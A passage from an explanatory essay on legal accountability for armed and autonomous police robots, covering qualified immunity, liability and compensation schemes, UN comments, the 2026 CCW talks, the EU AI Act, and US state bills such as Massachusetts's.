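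American law would make it hard for the paralysed man to win. Under qualified immunity, victims can't recover damages from an individual officer unless the officer violated a "clearly established" right, and courts often look for an earlier case with nearly identical facts. Isaacs and colleagues cite a case in which a police dog was released on a man sitting with his arms raised. An earlier ruling had established that officers may not release a dog on a suspect who is lying down, but the court held that this did not clearly establish the same right for a man who was sitting. Almost every injury by a new kind of robot would have some feature that no earlier case had.

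A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but it is liable under federal civil rights law only if its own policy or custom caused the injury. Machines might make that easier to prove, because a threshold that a police department wrote into its machines looks very much like a policy, while an officer's bad decision can be difficult to trace to one. No court seems to have decided this.

### How wide is the gap?

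Heyns warned in a 2013 report that lethal autonomous machines might be unacceptable because nobody could devise an adequate system of legal accountability for them. Human Rights Watch argues that operators could escape criminal liability for machine actions they could not predict or understand, and that civil claims against programmers would also face legal obstacles.

This is convincing about punishing individuals but less so about the state, which can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. In the Gibraltar case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to fire, but still found that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life. A government that armed a machine without adequate precautions could lose a case in the same way.

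Human policing also has an accountability gap, since American prosecutors rarely charge officers over killings. Machines would probably widen it if police could blame the software, but they might narrow it if investigators could see exactly what the software had done.

### Logs and strict liability

An officer's memory of a struggle may be wrong, and he may have reasons to lie. A machine could record what its sensors detected, the probability of attack it calculated, which threshold it applied and who had set that threshold. In the case of the man on the landing, investigators would also need to know which version of the software was running, when the warning reached the operator, and what was on her screen.

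Logs could also show that a supervisor's veto is only nominal. If she approved 400 proposals in a row, each in less than two seconds, nobody could plausibly claim that she had judged them.

But a log is useful only if investigators can get it and trust it. The police and the manufacturer would both have reasons to withhold or alter it after a bad injury, so the machine should send a copy at once to an independent body. A log might also show that the machine estimated a 40 per cent chance of an attack but not why it made that estimate. The Policing Project proposes automatic logs of human commands, routine outside audits, and redress through either a right to sue or an independent body.

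Under strict liability, the man would not have to prove who had been careless, only that the machine had wrongly injured him. The department could pay him first and then argue with the manufacturer about its share. A new European Union product liability directive moves partly in this direction. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, though the victim still has to show that a defect is likely. A machine that worked as designed but used a threshold the police had set too low might not count as defective.

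Isaacs and colleagues propose a compensation fund modelled on the American scheme for people injured by vaccines. Manufacturers and police would pay into it, and victims could claim without proving fault or overcoming qualified immunity. Regulators would set the charge for each product according to its safeguards and past claims. If 2,000 machines wrongly injured ten people a year and the average award was $200,000, the fund would need $1,000 per machine each year. A model that injured people twice as often would cost twice as much to insure.

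The fund would pay victims more reliably than lawsuits do, but a rich police department might treat the charge as the price of using force. Isaacs and colleagues therefore intend it to supplement regulation and lawsuits.

### Two UN comments

The UN Human Rights Committee has addressed autonomous weapons in two general comments, which interpret the Covenant authoritatively but do not themselves bind states. General Comment 36, on the right to life, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment", in war or in peace. It does not specify who decides whether the evidence is good enough.

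General Comment 37, from 2020, is stricter but narrower, since it concerns assemblies such as marches and sit-ins. Under it, fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly", however well they perform in tests. The ban covers only lethal force at assemblies, so it does not clearly apply to an autonomous drone that sprays tear gas on a crowd, or to a machine with a gun at a siege.

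### The Geneva conference of November 2026

At a Geneva meeting in November 2026, members of the UN weapons convention (CCW) gave a group of experts two more years, through 2028, to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They postponed deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST reports that the convention's 128 members act by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block formal treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the law of war already governs the technology. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

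The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes it as a watered-down agreement. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts must now produce a text by a deadline, but a single government can still stop that text from becoming law.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) normally covers armed conflict, not policing. Its first article, as amended in 2001, excludes riots and other disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. The members may give a new protocol a different scope, so they could extend the one under discussion to policing, but the argument in Geneva was about whether the law of war is sufficient. In a comment on earlier talks, the British campaign group Article 36 (2019) objected that even a reference to "applicable international law" does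 little to bring in human rights law when the surrounding text ties it to the CCW.

Human Rights Watch and its allies want a treaty that applies in all circumstances, including policing. It would require meaningful human control over every use of force and prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without it or that target people. They chose the words "use of force" so that the duty would cover police as well as soldiers. They also want the treaty negotiated in a forum that decides by vote. According to their 2025 report, at least 129 countries support a binding treaty of some kind, but not all of them necessarily want it to cover their police.

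A treaty made for war can restrict soldiers more than police. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits tear gas as a method of warfare but permits it for law enforcement. If the experts draft a protocol only for armed conflict, an army might have to give up an autonomous weapon that its country's police could still buy.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, excludes AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. An army's system comes under the Act if someone uses it for policing, even temporarily, so here too the task matters more than who carries it out.

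The EU AI Act places more limits on police software than on police use of force. Since February 2025 it has banned the use of AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It has also banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as preventing an imminent threat to life. The Act classifies a longer list of police uses as high-risk, including software that assesses evidence or a person's risk of offending.

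That list does not include using force. A machine that estimates whether a man will stab someone in the next ten seconds arguably assesses his risk of offending, but the drafters were probably thinking of software that police use at a desk. If the machine did count as high-risk, its makers would have to ensure that it kept logs and that a human could stop it, and to help its supervisors stay aware of automation bias.

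These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for police uses until December 2027 at the latest. Even when they apply, national law and human rights law, not these duties, will still determine when a machine may hurt anyone.

### American cities and states

US federal law bars people from flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon unless the aviation regulator authorises it. The ban concerns weapons readily capable of causing death or serious injury, so many less-lethal weapons may fall outside it. It also does not cover ground robots. Isaacs and colleagues counted 20 states with laws on police drones in 2023, mostly requiring warrants for surveillance. Only seven of those states addressed weapons, and North Dakota's law allows less-lethal ones.

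California requires police to get approval from elected officials for military-style equipment. Har and Lauer reported that in November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that let police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances. The supervisors reversed the decision the following week after a public backlash. EFF calls San Francisco the first city to ban deadly force by police robots, but objects that such a policy is too weak because it leaves out less-lethal weapons.

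Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended a New York City bill as a wider model. The bill would have barred police from using or threatening to use armed robots. A later New York State bill targeted civilians instead. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reports that a Montana bill also covered local police.

California's legislature unanimously passed a bill on armed robots in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), by the law firm Mintz, reports that he did so because the bill would have restricted potentially beneficial uses by police.

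The Massachusetts House of Representatives passed one of the most detailed bills by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026, and in July the bill was before a Senate committee. It would criminalize making, selling, owning or operating a remotely operated or autonomous robot with a weapon, including a weapon that fires chemical irritants or rubber bullets. The minimum sentence would be 18 months in prison.

The exception for police in the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would let them use armed robots only "for the destruction of property" when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) described the exception more broadly, reporting that police could use armed robots against "imminent threats". Police could blast open a door to reach a hostage,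 but the exception would not let them blow up the hostage-taker, as Dallas police did with their gunman. The bill would also prohibit anyone, including police, from using a robot to physically restrain a person.

The bill contains much of what accountability requires. Each quarter, police would have to report every use of an armed robot, including the target, purpose and legal reason, and the state would publish the reports once a year. Anyone injured by a violation could sue for damages or a court order, and would recover legal costs if they won. But the bill does not create an independent investigator, so the public would depend on the police department's own account of what happened.

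### What the manufacturers promise

Where no law covers armed robots, police may depend on what companies are willing to sell. In 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. The pledge binds only the companies that signed it, and Mintz notes that other sellers offer robots with flamethrowers. Boston Dynamics later testified in favor of the Massachusetts bill, which would hold the company's competitors to the same policy.

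A company can also change its policy. In June 2026, an interviewer asked Adam Bry, the head of Skydio, about the belief that Skydio would stop the military from arming its drones. Bry replied that the company had "gotten some things wrong", and called it "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban particular uses. EFF took this to mean that Skydio will not restrict any customers, including police. That goes beyond what Bry said, since the question was about soldiers, and there are good reasons to allow an army weapons that a police force should not have. But EFF's main point holds on either reading, because residents can't vote on a company's ethics, even when those ethics are all that keeps a police drone unarmed.

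The Policing Project would require manufacturers to be able to disable robots that police use unlawfully. This would give victims some protection where local officials refuse to act. It would also let a private company switch off public equipment, perhaps during a rescue, so a court or regulator should make that decision except in an emergency.

### Bans and regulated use

Few writers in this debate defend autonomous force against people. Isaacs and colleagues, who favour careful regulation of most police robots, call lethal autonomous weapons a "non-starter" for police. They fear that machines will malfunction and kill innocent people, and that qualified immunity would leave the victims' families with nothing. The harder dispute is over robots that a human controls.

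EFF opposes police arming any robot, whether a person or software controls it and whether or not the weapon is lethal. It fears mission creep, in which police acquire a tool for rare emergencies and then use it for ordinary work. In 2026 it added that a law must cover both drones and ground robots, prohibit every kind of bodily harm, and stop cities from buying armed machines. Guariglia addressed the subject again in November, advising legislators who are drafting such bans.

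A ban is also easier to enforce than a standard. An inspector can see whether a robot carries a Taser, but would have to study each encounter to learn whether the operator used it as a last resort. A ban also prevents people from relying too much on a machine's advice to shoot, because the machine cannot shoot.

The strongest reason to regulate armed police robots rather than ban them is that a ban will sometimes lead to a death. If a remotely operated robot could stun a hostage-taker whom officers would otherwise have to shoot, he might die because of the ban, and so might the hostage. Isaacs and colleagues also doubt that bans would last. If police stood by during a massacre that an armed robot could have stopped, legislators might rush to repeal the ban without replacing it.

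One proposal would hold robotic force to stricter standards than human force. Because the operator is safe, she would have strong duties to de-escalate. The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved its use, and an independent public review would follow every use. Legislators might also allow robotic force only as a milder substitute for lethal force.

The lock protects people only if the supervisor checks for herself. If she sees the same video as the operator, with the same box drawn around the supposed gun, she may repeat the mistake, as the security contractor did in Detroit.

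The condition that robots must replace lethal force is the most promising of these standards because it addresses the danger of a safe and convenient weapon leading to more force overall. An operator can always claim that officers would otherwise have fired, so the condition is almost impossible to check in a single case, but a city could check it over a year. If its police used robotic force 40 times while their shootings fell from 20 to 15, at most about five of the 40 uses replaced a shooting, unless shootings would otherwise have increased.

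Isaacs and colleagues recommend that legislators authorise only narrowly defined robots, so that police need new approval when the technology changes. Legislators could also make each permission expire after a year or two. To renew it, the police would have to produce figures that justified doing so, and opponents would not need to win a vote to take the weapon away.
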